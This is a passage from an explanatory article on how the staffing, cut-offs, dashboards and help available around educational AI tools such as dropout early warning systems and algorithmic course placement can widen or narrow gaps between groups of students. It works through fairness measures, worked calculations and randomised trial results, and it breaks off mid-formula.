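# How school systems around AI can widen educational inequality, even when the model is fair

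## The model and the school system around it

Schools and education authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which students will drop out, place students in courses, grade their work, tutor them and divide up money. Most of these tools rely on a predictive model, a program that learns from past students' records to estimate something about a current student, such as the chance of finishing high school. Much of the research on fairness has examined whether these models are equally accurate for different groups. But people also decide whether to buy a model, which of its results count as worrying and how to display them, and teachers with limited time may or may not act on those results. These purchases, rules and displays, along with the staff, devices and help available to students, make up the system around the model. That system can widen the gap in outcomes between advantaged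 and disadvantaged students even when the model treats both alike, and it can also narrow the gap. Scholars call the model and its surroundings together a socio-technical system.

Early warning systems give schools a score or coloured label for each student, so that staff can step in before the student fails or drops out. Course placement tools estimate which level of maths or English a student can handle. Automated graders predict the mark a human reader would have given. Tutoring software picks the next exercise based on an estimate of what the student has mastered. Some funding formulas give schools extra money based on how many of their students a model rates as at risk. Some American principals also use AI to reduce absenteeism and set goals for teachers, as Banerji (2026) reported in *Can AI Crack the Code on Some of the Biggest Challenges*.

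### One student's record

Early warning systems show the whole chain most clearly. In a hypothetical case from when Wisconsin still ran its own dropout predictions, a school records an eighth-grader's absences and suspensions, and her district (the local authority that runs the public schools) reports them to the state. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the state's model combined the previous year's attendance, days lost to suspension or expulsion, changes of school, and maths and English test results with the student's school and a set of demographic attributes. Its risk score, from 0 to 100, was the estimated chance of graduating within four years of entering high school. A score of 60 meant that 60% of past students with similar records had graduated on time.

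A score has no effect until someone sets a cut-off. Wisconsin chose 78.5 and compared it with the score plus or minus a margin of error. Suppose a student scores 72 with a margin of 5. The top of her range is 77, below the cut-off, so she is flagged "high risk". With a margin of 8, the range reaches 80 and she is flagged "moderate", though her score is still 72. When the state brought in a new exam, the margins on its preliminary scores for 2016–17 grew, so the model put more students in the moderate band and fewer in the high and low ones. Schools could replace 78.5 with their own cut-off.

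In other places, a company controls more of the process. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) points out that small districts often have too few past students to train an accurate model and have to borrow data from others. They therefore tend to depend on a state or a vendor. Kentucky gives its districts a commercial tool for free, according to the Kentucky Department of Education's *Targeted Interventions*. The tool's manual, Infinite Campus' *Early Warning*, describes a score from 50 to 150 for how likely a student is to move up to the next grade. The score's inputs include household demographics and the number of logins to the school's online portal, and a family without a good internet connection would struggle to log in often.

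The vendor also chose the default colours. Red covers the lowest-scoring 5% of students, yellow runs up to 21%, and green covers the rest. Staff can change these cutoffs, but they reset whenever someone refreshes the page. The defaults flag a fixed share of students, whatever their level of risk. A counsellor viewing one school with the defaults on will see about one student in twenty in red, whether one in a hundred students there is likely to drop out or one in five.

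Ohio gives its districts more say. Its main flags don't use machine learning, although the state plans to add a machine-learning model. According to *Ohio District Data Exchange* (Szymanski, 2026), the state flags students who missed at least 10% of the latest term, were suspended or expelled for at least a day in the past nine weeks, or have an F in a current course. It recalculates the flags each weekend. Districts decide which staff can see the results and can change the state's thresholds, for instance by raising the absence threshold to 20% for middle schools. A middle school student who missed 15% of the term would then be flagged for absence in a district that kept the state's threshold but not in one that raised it to 20%.

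Teachers and counsellors largely decide what happens after a student is flagged. Wisconsin described its score as a starting point for inquiry and urged schools to combine it with what they knew locally, but could not make them do so. Staff can also assign an intervention, such as tutoring, counselling or a call home, only if it exists. Ohio is building a module in which each district lists the interventions it offers and names a staff member to deliver each one, so a district with a short list will have little to assign. What a district can offer depends partly on funding. In 2011 Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), but the governor instead cut nearly $800 million from state funding for public schools, and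 the state went on to produce the scores.

Authorities can also cut off access to AI tools or their data altogether. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew its early warning data on 12 October 2023 to reconsider what tools schools needed. *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026) reported that Los Angeles, the second-largest school system in the United States, had barred all students from using AI tools for the 2026–27 school year while it reviewed its policies.

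### Three measures of model bias

Model bias is a difference between groups in how accurate a model's outputs are, or in which direction they err. Studies often measure it by comparing groups on calibration, false alarms and missed students. A model is calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual ones, so that about 80% of the students given an 80% chance of graduating do graduate. A false alarm is a flag on a student who goes on to graduate, and a missed student is an unflagged student who does not graduate. The invented numbers below describe a model with only two possible scores, in a school system that flags everyone who scores under 70%.

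| | Group A (100 students) | Group B (100 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score 90%, no flag | 80 students, 72 graduate | 40 students, 36 graduate |
| Score 50%, flag | 20 students, 10 graduate | 60 students, 30 graduate |
| False alarms | 10 of 82 graduates (12%) | 30 of 66 graduates (45%) |
| Missed students | 8 of 18 non-graduates (44%) | 4 of 34 non-graduates (12%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, so scores of 90% and 50% each mean the same thing in both groups. Yet future graduates in group B are almost four times as likely as those in group A to be flagged needlessly, and future non-graduates in group A are almost four times as likely as those in group B not to be flagged.

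Better engineering would not remove the conflict, short of a model that never errs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of it, and the core of the proof is short. Let g be the share of a group that graduates, y the average score of those who will graduate and x the average score of those who won't. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of graduates, so

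gy + (1 − g)x = g, and therefore x / (1 − y) = g / (1 − g).

Two groups can have the same x and the same y only if they have the same g, unless the model gives every future graduate 100% and everyone else 0%. In the table, g is 0.82 for group A and 0.66 for group B, and future graduates score 85% on average in A and 72% in B. False alarms and missed students also tend to differ between the groups, because a group with more low scores has more students below any given cut-off.

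Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) rejects equal score distributions among students with the same outcome as a test for risk scores, on the ground that the test penalises models that are calibrated and rank students equally well in both groups. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, warn that instructors may expect less of a student who is wrongly flagged and treat them in ways that lower their results, while a student the model misses gets no help. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because calibration is a property of the score, while false alarms and missed students arise only once someone picks a cut-off. Kizilcec and Lee note that equal error rates typically require a different cut-off for each group. Two students with the same score could then be treated differently because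 of their group, which many people would also call unfair.

### What counts as amplification

Amplification means that a system makes a gap larger than it would otherwise have been. Last year's gap is a poor baseline because the gap might have changed anyway. Suppose the graduation gap between two groups was 20 percentage points last year and would have fallen to 15 without an early warning system. If a district adopts the system and the gap falls only to 18, the system has amplified the gap by 3 points, even though the gap is smaller than it was last year.

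A school without a model usually still has some way of choosing whom to help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adopts the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model, such as applying manual rules and priority categories or leaving decisions to staff discretion. In a school, that could be an absence rule like Ohio's or a counsellor's memory of who seemed to be struggling. Both have their own biases, which a fair comparison with the model has to include.

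Suppose that without the system, 90% of the advantaged group and 75% of the disadvantaged group would graduate, a gap of 15 points. If the rates with the system are 90% and 72%, fewer disadvantaged students graduate and the gap widens to 18 points. The gap is also 18 points if the rates are 95% and 77%, although both groups have gained. If the rates are 92% and 82%, the gap narrows to 10 points. Readers who saw only the gap could not tell whether the disadvantaged group had lost or had just gained less than the other group, and readers who saw only the average graduation rate could not tell that the gap had widened.

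Kizilcec and Lee suggest that most observers would consider a widening gap less fair than a constant one, but would still prefer it to a system from which the disadvantaged group gains nothing. They also judge that most studies of educational technology fit the widening pattern. The four studies they cite as support date from 1998 to 2013, so they are more relevant to earlier school and home computing than to predictive models, and Kizilcec and Lee list several later exceptions. The widening pattern is therefore a reasonable starting assumption, but not much more.

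### The wider view

The argument that fairness depends on the whole system around a model entered computer science largely from outside education. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) criticises abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a component only by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. The paper names five traps that follow from this habit. The "framing trap" is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. The paper's example is a judge who receives a risk score for a defendant. The developer may promise that, at given cut-offs, racial disparity will stay under some percentage. If the judge follows the score only some of the time, the promise may no longer hold, and if she departs from it more readily for some defendants than for others, it may be worthless. A school is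 in the same position when a counsellor calls home about some flags and dismisses others. The "ripple effect trap" concerns how a tool changes the people who use it. Judges may defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or resent it as an intrusion. The paper does not measure these effects in schools, but its reasoning does not depend on anything specific to courts.

Holstein and Doroudi (2021) brought the same concern to classrooms in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, which proposes four lenses, or places to look for the source of an unequal result. The system lens covers everything apart from the AI itself, such as price, language, and whether a product's design matches the way students work. In a 2015 survey that they cite, 15% of American families with children had no internet subscription. Many tutoring programs assume one student per screen, but in some cultures students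 prefer to work together. The data lens covers what a model learned from. If teachers marked the essays of some groups too harshly, a grader trained on those marks will also mark them too harshly. The algorithm lens covers choices inside the software. Doroudi had earlier shown, with Emma Brunskill, that a tutor that fits one learning model to all students is likely to give slower learners less practice than they need.

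The human–algorithm lens is the most relevant to how a fair model can have unfair results. Holstein and Doroudi describe two hypothetical dashboards that run on identical algorithms and differ only in what the teacher sees. One leads teachers to question their beliefs about a student's ability, and the other mostly confirms those beliefs, including the mistaken ones. Both would score the same on an accuracy test. The chapter reviews other people's studies and does not estimate how large any of these effects are. It also does not treat inequality as the expected outcome. Software could provide teaching where there was none, or prompt teachers to notice their own biases, though policymakers might then use the software as an excuse to cut staff.

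Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argue more radically that comparing accuracy between groups cannot reveal structural injustice, by which they mean inequality that institutions reproduce through their ordinary routines. Such a comparison treats groups as interchangeable, although schools and the wider society treat them differently. It also leaves the software's task unquestioned. Their clearest example is remote exam software that watches students for suspicious behaviour. Even if engineers made it equally accurate for every group, it would still penalise a disabled student, or one looking after a child, whose behaviour falls outside its definition of normal. They object to dropout prediction on similar grounds. The model learns from outcomes that unequal schooling produced, the "at risk" label can become self-fulfilling, and a school that knows who may leave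 does not thereby know how to keep them. They fault Kizilcec and Lee for assuming that the technology is generally beneficial and asking only how to share out the benefits.

This argument is a strong case against relying on accuracy tests alone, but it is weaker as a forecast. Madaio and colleagues write that at-risk prediction continues to harm marginalised students, but they do not compare outcomes with and without it. Bouakaz and Khalid (2025), in *AI in Education*, conclude that AI can intensify existing disparities, based on a synthesis of literature and cases. Doing without a model also leaves the shortage of help in place. A counsellor with forty tutoring places and two hundred struggling students still has to choose among them, and without a score may well favour those whose parents phone most often.

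## How an unbiased model can widen a gap: a worked calculation

A risk score helps a student only if several things happen in turn. The model has to flag the student, staff have to look at the flag and act on it, and the action has to work. If one of these steps fails completely, the student gains nothing, however well the others go. So the steps multiply:

students helped = students in need × share the model finds × share whose school uses the score × share of flags acted on × effect of the action

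"Students helped" here means students who graduate because of the system and otherwise would not have.

Students in need are those at enough risk that the school would want to help them. The share the model finds is the proportion of these students that it flags. The third factor is the share of flagged students whose counsellor looks at the score. Across a district, this share falls if some schools never open the tool. The fourth is the share of those flags that lead to an intervention. The effect is how much the intervention raises a student's chance of graduating, compared with what the school would have done without the model. An effect of 0.20 means that twenty more students graduate out of every hundred who get the help.

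The formula crudely treats every student at a school as average. If counsellors start with the students they can help most, the true total will be higher than the product. The formula also leaves out harm, such as the lower expectations that a needless flag may bring.

A model audit tests a model's outputs for accuracy and for differences between groups, so it measures only the second of the five numbers. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that nobody can judge fairness without distinguishing a prediction from the decision someone makes with it. People often don't follow algorithmic predictions, and some prefer a human forecast even when the algorithm's is more accurate.

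### Two schools with the same model

Schools A and B are invented. Each has 100 students in need. Without the system, 70 of them would graduate at A and 60 at B.

| | School A | School B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students in need | 100 | 100 |
| Share the model finds | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share whose school uses the score | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Share of flags acted on | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Effect of the action | 0.20 | 0.10 |
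| Students helped | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Graduates without the system | 70 | 60 |
| Graduates with the system | 80.1 | 61.4 |

The model finds the same share of students in need at both schools, and both schools gain, but the gap between them grows from 10 graduates to 18.6. B's use of the score is two-thirds of A's, its follow-up is a bit under half of A's, and its help is half as effective. None of these shortfalls looks disastrous on its own, but multiplied together they leave B with one-seventh of A's gain.

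Suppose the district notices the gap and wants to close it. The next table shows what several changes would do.

| Change | Students helped at B | Gap between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.4 | 18.6 |
| A perfect model at B only | 1.8 | 18.3 |
| A perfect model at both schools | 1.8 | 20.8 |
| B matches A's use and follow-up | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| B matches A's effect | 2.9 | 17.2 |
| B matches A on all three | 10.1 | 10.0 |

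A model that found every student in need at B would add only 0.4 graduates there, while matching A's use and follow-up would add 3.6. Giving both schools an equally improved model, even a perfect one, would widen the gap, because A turns each extra flag into more graduates than B does. With these numbers, the system widens the gap by 10.8 graduates times the share of students in need that the model finds. Bringing B up to A's standard in everything would only restore the original gap of 10.

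The numbers illustrate the mechanism, and a real district might look quite different. For example, its poorer schools might have the most committed counsellors.

### When the gap narrows

The first factor usually favours the disadvantaged school, because it has more students in need. Suppose A and B have the same total enrolment, but B has more students in need than A's 100. If every other factor were equal, including how well the schools use the score and follow it up, the gap would narrow. In the example, though, B helps only 1.44 students for every 100 in need, so it would have to have about 700 such students to match A's gain of 10.1.

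A district can also send help to B first. In the example, the two schools together act on about 65 flags, 50 at A and 14 at B. If the district ran the help itself and offered all 65 places to B's flagged students, and the help was only as effective as B's own, B would gain 6.5 graduates and A none. The gap would shrink to 3.5, but the total gain would fall from 11.5 graduates to 6.5. If the district's help were as effective as A's, B would gain 13 graduates and overtake A by 3, and the total gain would also rise. Putting B first therefore reduces the total number of graduates only if the help works less well there.

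A school system can target whole schools instead of individual students. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals beats choosing whole units, such as schools, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. Evidence from real programmes is mixed. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites work on Wisconsin, where early warning could deliver much of its value without predicting individual students' risk, and an eviction-prevention programme that did much better by approaching selected people than selected neighbourhoods.

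The gap can also narrow if A's counsellors already help as many students as they can and the score doesn't improve their choice of whom to help. A then gains nothing, and B's small gain of 1.4 brings the gap down to 8.6.

### When staff numbers are fixed

The formula treats the share of flags acted on as a constant, but in most schools it depends on how many flags there are. A counsellor with time for 40 students will see 40 whether the model flags 80 or 160. Once flags outnumber places, finding more of the students in need doesn't help unless more of the places go to them.

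*Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) calculates a model's advantage over giving everyone an equal chance of help, in clinical follow-up and similar services. This advantage depends only on the proportion of flags that are correct, the proportion of people in need whom the model flags, how common the need is, and how many people the service can reach. When there are fewer places than flags, the advantage is the proportion of flags that are correct divided by the proportion of people who are in need.

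Two more invented schools each have 400 students, 100 of them in need. School A has 40 tutoring places and school B has 10. At both, tutoring raises the chance that a student in need graduates by 0.20. If the schools assigned places by lottery, a quarter would go to students in need on average, 10 at A and 2.5 at B, producing 2 extra graduates at A and 0.5 at B. A model whose flags are correct half the time doubles both figures, to 4 and 1, so the difference in extra graduates grows from 1.5 to 3. If its flags were correct three-quarters of the time, the difference would be 4.5. With the original model, adding ten places at B would reduce the difference from 3 to 2.

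So with fixed staff, an equally accurate model still widens the gap, because it makes every place more valuable and A has more places. There is some mathematical work on how a district should divide its spending between accuracy and places.

### Better prediction or more places

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two directly. He assumes one kind of help that benefits most people who get it, a cap on the share of the population who can have it, and a planner who wants the largest total benefit. The planner predicts each person's gain from the help, which is not the same as their risk, and hands out places from the largest predicted gain down. In his first version, gains follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The total benefit per head of population is then

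αμ + γσφ(z)

where α is the share of people with a place, μ the average gain, σ the standard deviation of gains, and γ the correlation between predicted and actual gains. The cut-off z is the point on a standard bell curve that only a share α of people exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. The first term is what a lottery would achieve, and the second is the extra that comes from choosing well.

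Adding places raises the total at a rate of μ + γσz. Improving the correlation raises it at a rate of σφ(z), which is close to σαz for small α. When gains vary a lot from person to person, the μ term hardly matters and the ratio of the two rates is roughly γ/α, which Perdomo calls the prediction-access ratio. The ratio is large when places are scarce because a better model only improves the choice of who fills those few places, while a new place gives one more person the full gain.

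For a school that can tutor 3% of its students, with a correlation of 0.3 (so that the model explains 9% of the variation in gains), the ratio is about 10. Perdomo proves only bounds, which here mean that adding places for another 1% of students is worth between 2.5 and 10 times as much as raising the correlation by 0.01. Better prediction is certainly the better buy if the extra places cost more than ten times as much as the improved model. It is also better when the model is very weak relative to the number of places, since the ratio falls below 1 once the correlation γ is smaller than the share of places α.

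In Perdomo's second version, the benefit is all or nothing, such as graduating on time, and fewer than one person in ten would benefit. The case for adding places is stronger here. With a model that explains 20% of the variation in the underlying score, halving the number of places makes the ratio about 2.4 times as large, whereas in the first version it doubles. The planner should add places until there are about as many places as people who would benefit, and only then work on the model.

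A school would struggle to meet some of these conditions. Early warning systems predict who will fail to graduate, and the students at greatest risk are not always the ones tutoring helps most. Perdomo also limits his results to help that rarely does harm and to planners who know what places and predictions cost. His planner tries to maximize the total gain, so a gain at A counts as much as a gain at B.

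Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, change that last assumption. Their planner can screen only a limited share of the population and wants to find as many as possible of the people with the worst outcomes, say the bottom 20%. They again assume that outcomes and errors follow bell curves. They also assume that screening someone who turns out to be fine does no harm, which is doubtful in schools, where it risks lowering expectations of the student.

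They call prediction a first- and last-mile effort because small improvements matter most when the model explains almost nothing, or when it explains almost everything and the planner can screen exactly as many people as are in the target group. If the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation and the planner can screen no more people than the target group contains, screening an extra percentage point of the population helps at least as much as explaining an extra percentage point of the variation. This holds for target groups of between 3% and half of the population.

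The study tested this on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, where the target group was people who stayed unemployed for more than a year. Its model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were out of work. If an office could screen 10% of jobseekers, the model identified 28% of the target group, and at 25% it identified 56%. To reach three-quarters of the group, an office would have needed to screen a share of jobseekers about 25 percentage points larger than the target group's share. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper identified only 1–8% fewer of the people in need than the more complex model did. This is encouraging for small districts, which could use a similar tool without a vendor, although the result may not hold for students.

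The answer can still change with the goal. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues used a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate cash transfers to the poor. When they counted the poor households reached, widening the programme did far more at the margin than collecting data on more households, though it also cost about eight times as much per household. Under a standard measure that gives more weight to the very poorest, much of the early budget was better spent on data. Similarly, a district that counts how many more students graduate could reach a different answer from one that gives extra weight to the students furthest behind.

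For schools A and B, these results matter mainly because of how scarce places are. If B has far fewer places than students in need, it is in the range where all the bell-curve models favour adding places over improving accuracy. The papers cover only one planner and one population, so applying them to two schools is an inference from their results.

### Knowing who is at risk, and knowing what to do

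So far, help has been a single thing that a school gives or withholds, but a school usually has to decide which kind of help to offer, and a risk score doesn't settle this. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) ask when an accurate forecast is also the best guide to action. In their model, several hidden conditions together determine a student's outcome, such as whether a job leaves time to study or whether the student has mastered the calculus a course requires. An official can pay to change one of these conditions, for example with financial aid or tutoring, but can observe only a limited number of things first. The model makes the generous assumption that the official knows exactly how the conditions produce the outcome.

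In the paper's simplest case, students return for a second year only if they have both enough money and enough calculus. Suppose a quarter of 100 students lack each one, independently of the other. About 56 students will return without help, nearly 19 lack only money, nearly 19 lack only calculus and 6 lack both. A perfect forecast would flag the 44 who won't return, but it wouldn't show which problem each of them has. If the college gives all 44 financial aid, it keeps 19 of them and wastes the money spent on the other 25. If aid for one student costs 0.3 of what keeping a student is worth, the net benefit is about 5.6 students' worth. Asking every student one question about money and aiding the 25 who are short would give 11.3, about twice as much, even though the answers predict who will leave less accurately than the forecast does. The most useful single piece of information is whether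 a student lacks only money, and aiding just those students gives 13.1.

Liu and colleagues then prove a general result for outcomes and conditions that are each either good or bad. If the same action would secure a good outcome for everybody, a perfect forecast is the best single thing to observe, whatever the action costs. Otherwise some other observation beats it. When several things can be observed together, the forecast belongs in the best set only if it adds nothing to the others or if one action works for every student it singles out.

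The proof assumes the official can observe anything about the hidden conditions, including combinations that no real test could measure. It therefore shows that something better than a forecast exists, but not that a school could obtain it. Some approximations exist. Liu and colleagues suggest that an American federal Pell grant comes close, because it goes to students who have exceptional financial need and are in good academic standing, so they probably lack money. They also point to Georgia State University, which built its student support around several risk factors that staff could act on, with positive results.

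In the formula, this problem is part of the effect. Suppose the model correctly flags a student at each school, and both schools act on the flag. A counsellor at school A with time for a conversation can find out that the student works nights. At school B, the flag may lead to a standard letter or to tutoring that the student has no time to attend.

### Toyama's amplification thesis

The multiplication in the formula is an example of a general claim by Kentaro Toyama, who worked at Microsoft Research India from 2005 to 2009, studying how the world's poor use technology. Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, starts from the premise that technology multiplies what people are able and willing to do. It doesn't add a fixed benefit or make up for missing ability or will. His second premise is that people already differ in access, capacity and motivation. Access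 differs because devices cost money and companies design for customers who can pay. Capacity includes education, confidence and connections, and Toyama attributes motivation largely to upbringing and circumstances. He adds that all three differences tend to favour people who are already better off, so technology tends to widen gaps, and handing it out equally would remove only the difference in access.

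To isolate the effect of capacity, he imagines a researcher and a poor farmer who each get an internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more, and since the computers are identical, the difference must come from the people. His main real-world example is telecentres, internet kiosks that governments and charities set up in poor villages. Many closed within months or years because they couldn't cover their costs, and the few that did well nearly always had a devoted organisation or a talented entrepreneur behind them. For schools, he relies on Mark Warschauer's research, which found that computers improved education in well-run schools with strong teachers but did nothing or did harm in schools struggling with the basics.

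Toyama concludes that a government should invest first in whatever is scarcest, which in the poorest places is usually trained people. *Kentaro Toyama Responds* backs this with the economist Leigh Linden's randomised trials in India and Colombia, in which computers helped when they supplemented teaching and hurt when they replaced it. A large computer programme did little, apparently because teachers didn't build it into their lessons. In the formula, that would be a third factor close to zero.

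Multiplication by itself does not favour advantaged schools, because a tool's benefit is multiplied by need as well as capacity, and need is often greatest where capacity is lowest. An early warning system can do little for a school where nearly everybody graduates anyway. The advantaged school gains more only if the difference in capacity is larger than the difference in need, so Toyama's thesis doesn't follow from his premises alone.

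Toyama's thesis also risks being circular. When a mobile phone project in Niger improved adult literacy, he credited the charity whose eight-month course the phones supplemented. He may well be right, but if every success is taken as proof that capacity was already there, no success can count against the thesis. A fair test would measure capacity before the technology arrives.

Other objections came from a forum in Boston Review, where Archon Fung, a scholar of democratic governance, agreed that technology amplifies motives and abilities but argued that these do not exist independently of particular tools. His three-year-old son could find and play a favourite game on an iPhone, which few people would have predicted from the child's computer skills. Fung proposed designing tools specifically for the least advantaged, which he called affirmative-action engineering. Another contributor pointed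 to "self-enacting" programmes that work without a capable or well-meaning institution behind them, but granted that they may be the exception. Toyama replied to Fung that powerful technologies serve many purposes, and that the rich, skilled and well connected will inevitably make better use of them. That is plausible for the internet but less so for a tutoring program that teaches only fractions, and some randomised trials of educational software have found that gaps narrowed.

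Generative AI is a harder case for Toyama because it can do part of the work that his thesis assigns to human capacity. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve in writing and let a random group use an AI assistant. Both groups, the more and the less educated, scored higher with the assistant, but the gap between them was about three-quarters smaller, at 0.139 SD compared with 0.548 SD without it.

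The experiment removed two of Toyama's three differences, since everyone in the AI group had the assistant on screen and could earn a reward for doing well. The result on the third, capacity, contradicts him, though not completely, because the better-educated participants used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed prompts. In follow-up questions without the assistant, the less educated participants who had used it kept part of their gain but scored 0.2 SD below the better educated who had also used it.

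Cruces and colleagues also review studies that found the opposite, including a trial in which AI business advice helped stronger Kenyan entrepreneurs and hurt weaker ones. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) suggests that AI narrows differences on routine tasks with clear standards and widens them on complex tasks, where people need expertise to direct it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how a gap could open over time, in which skilled users check the AI's output and gain from it, while less skilled users rely on it too much and lose some of their skill. The paper cites evidence that high-achieving students get more out of computer-assisted learning because they spend more time on it and master more skills. This is an example of Toyama's differential motivation among students who are all taught the same material.

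## Randomised trials of placement, warning and tutoring systems

A randomised trial measures the combined effect of every step from model to student. Researchers randomly choose which students or schools get a system, so the two groups are alike on average beforehand, and a later difference too large to be luck comes from the system. That difference depends on the model, the cut-off, whether staff open the tool and whether the help works. If nothing improves, a simple two-group trial can't show which step failed.

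To detect amplification, researchers have to estimate the effect for each group separately and compare the results. With two groups of equal size, the margin of error on the difference between their effects is twice the margin on the overall effect, so a trial needs four times as many students to measure a change in the gap as precisely as the average effect.

Trials that randomly assign students within each school give precise estimates, but they can't show how a well-staffed school would fare against a poorly staffed one. Trials that randomly assign whole schools can show this, but the number of schools limits their precision, and few include more than a few dozen.

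Schools in trials have usually agreed to take part, and researchers often supply training, technical support or extra staff. An ordinary district that receives only a login may use the same tool much less. Many trials also last only a year or two, too short to follow a ninth-grader through the four years to graduation.

### Placing college students by algorithm

American community colleges, which offer two-year degrees, mostly admit anyone who has finished high school. Many then use a test to decide who can start college-level maths and English and who must first take a remedial course, which costs tuition but earns no credit towards a degree. Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, tried an alternative on 12,526 new students at seven community colleges in New York State.

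The researchers fitted a model for each college to past students' records. It estimated a student's chance of getting a C or better in the first college-level course from high school grades, years since leaving school, type of diploma and score on ACCUPLACER, the most widely used placement test. They used linear regression because the colleges' placement software could handle little else. Test scores typically explained less than 1% of the variation in who passed English and roughly 10% in maths. High school grades explained about another 10% in both subjects.

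When students sat the placement test, the software picked at random whether the test alone or the algorithm would place them. Neither they nor their instructors knew which. These are the results for the first term:

| First-term outcome | Placed by test | Change with the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placed in college-level maths | 37.6% | +6.6 points |
| Enrolled in it | 28.0% | +2.6 points |
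| Passed it | 15.5% | +1.9 points |
| Placed in college-level English | 49.2% | +32.2 points |
| Enrolled in it | 47.1% | +13.6 points |
| Passed it | 29.2% | +7.0 points |

The gains shrink at each step, partly because students can put off a course they are entitled to take. Students placed by the algorithm attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits than the average of 3.5 under the test. They earned about 0.6 more college credits on a base of 16.8, a gain barely distinguishable from zero, but the gain was 1.3 credits for students who were placed in both subjects. Students passed 63% of the college credits they attempted under the algorithm, compared with 64% under the test.

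### Which gaps narrowed

Bergman and colleagues report that the algorithm generally, though not always, narrowed differences between groups. Their estimates for placement are more mixed than this summary suggests. The table compares groups by adding each group's estimated gain to its placement rate under the test. A negative number means the second group is ahead.

| Lead in college-level placement | Under the test | Under the algorithm | Change survives correction for multiple tests |
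| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths: white over Black students | 11.3 points | 16.6 points | no |
| Maths: white over Hispanic students | −1.8 | 5.3 | yes |
| Maths: men over women | 9.0 | −3.7 | yes |
| Maths: others over Pell grant recipients | 8.0 | 10.2 | no |
| English: white over Black students | 16.6 | 7.8 | yes |
| English: white over Hispanic students | 3.5 | 2.3 | no |
| English: men over women | 0.2 | −1.5 | no |
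| English: others over Pell grant recipients | 2.0 | 8.2 | no |

The correction is needed because the researchers ran 16 comparisons, including some on credits, and about one would look significant by luck alone. Four remained significant after the correction. Women overtook men in maths placement, the Black–white gap in English placement roughly halved, and Pell recipients (students from poorer families) cut their remedial credits by more than other students did. In the fourth, Hispanic students gained 3.6 points in maths placement while white students gained 10.7, a clear case of amplification. Pell recipients also gained 6 points less than other students in English placement. That difference looks large relative to the margins of error, but the researchers don't list it among the four.

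The colleges' own choices may explain part of the Hispanic result, though the paper doesn't test this. Each college set its own cut-off, and one college enrolled about three-fifths of the Hispanic students in the trial but only about a fifth of the white students. If that college's maths department chose a strict cut-off, Hispanic students as a whole would gain little, however fair the model was.

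Wider access did not lead to more failure in any one group. Pass rates were slightly lower in a few estimates, among white students in English and among men, but none of these differences remained statistically significant after the correction.

### Learning only from the students who got in

A college has grades in college-level English only for the students it let into the course. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the outcome a model learns from exists only for people whom an earlier decision let through. To score the other students, the model has to extend the pattern it found among those who got in. If the old placement rule mostly kept out one group, the model has the least data on that group, and checking it against the same records won't reveal its mistakes about the students who were kept out, because they have no grades in those records.

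A college can normally fit a placement model only to students whom its test let into the college-level course, because it has no course grades for the others. Bergman and colleagues could largely avoid this problem in their trial. At one of the colleges, 99% of students eligible for English placement, and 93% of those eligible for maths placement, would have entered the college-level course under the test, the algorithm or both. Because chance decided which system applied, the researchers could see grades for a random sample of nearly all these students. They then compared a model fitted only to students whom the test would have let in with one fitted to the full range.

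How the model was built made almost no difference in maths. The two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.94, and their average squared errors were 0.23 and 0.22. In English the correlation was only 0.22, and the errors were 0.39 for the model built in the usual way and 0.23 for the other. The first model therefore did worse than forecasting a 50% chance for every student, which would give an error of exactly 0.25. This evidence comes from one college, with about 900 students in the English sample, but it suggests that a placement tool's fit to the past admissions it was trained on may not show how well it predicts.

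Schools usually learn whether each student graduated, so dropout models don't have exactly this problem, but they have a related one. When a good counsellor helps a struggling student graduate, the student is recorded as a graduate, and the model learns that similar students are at low risk.

The same college let the researchers measure how each system treated students of equal ability to pass. Their measure is

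Δ = (a₀ − b₀)(1 − μ) + (a₁ − b₁)μ

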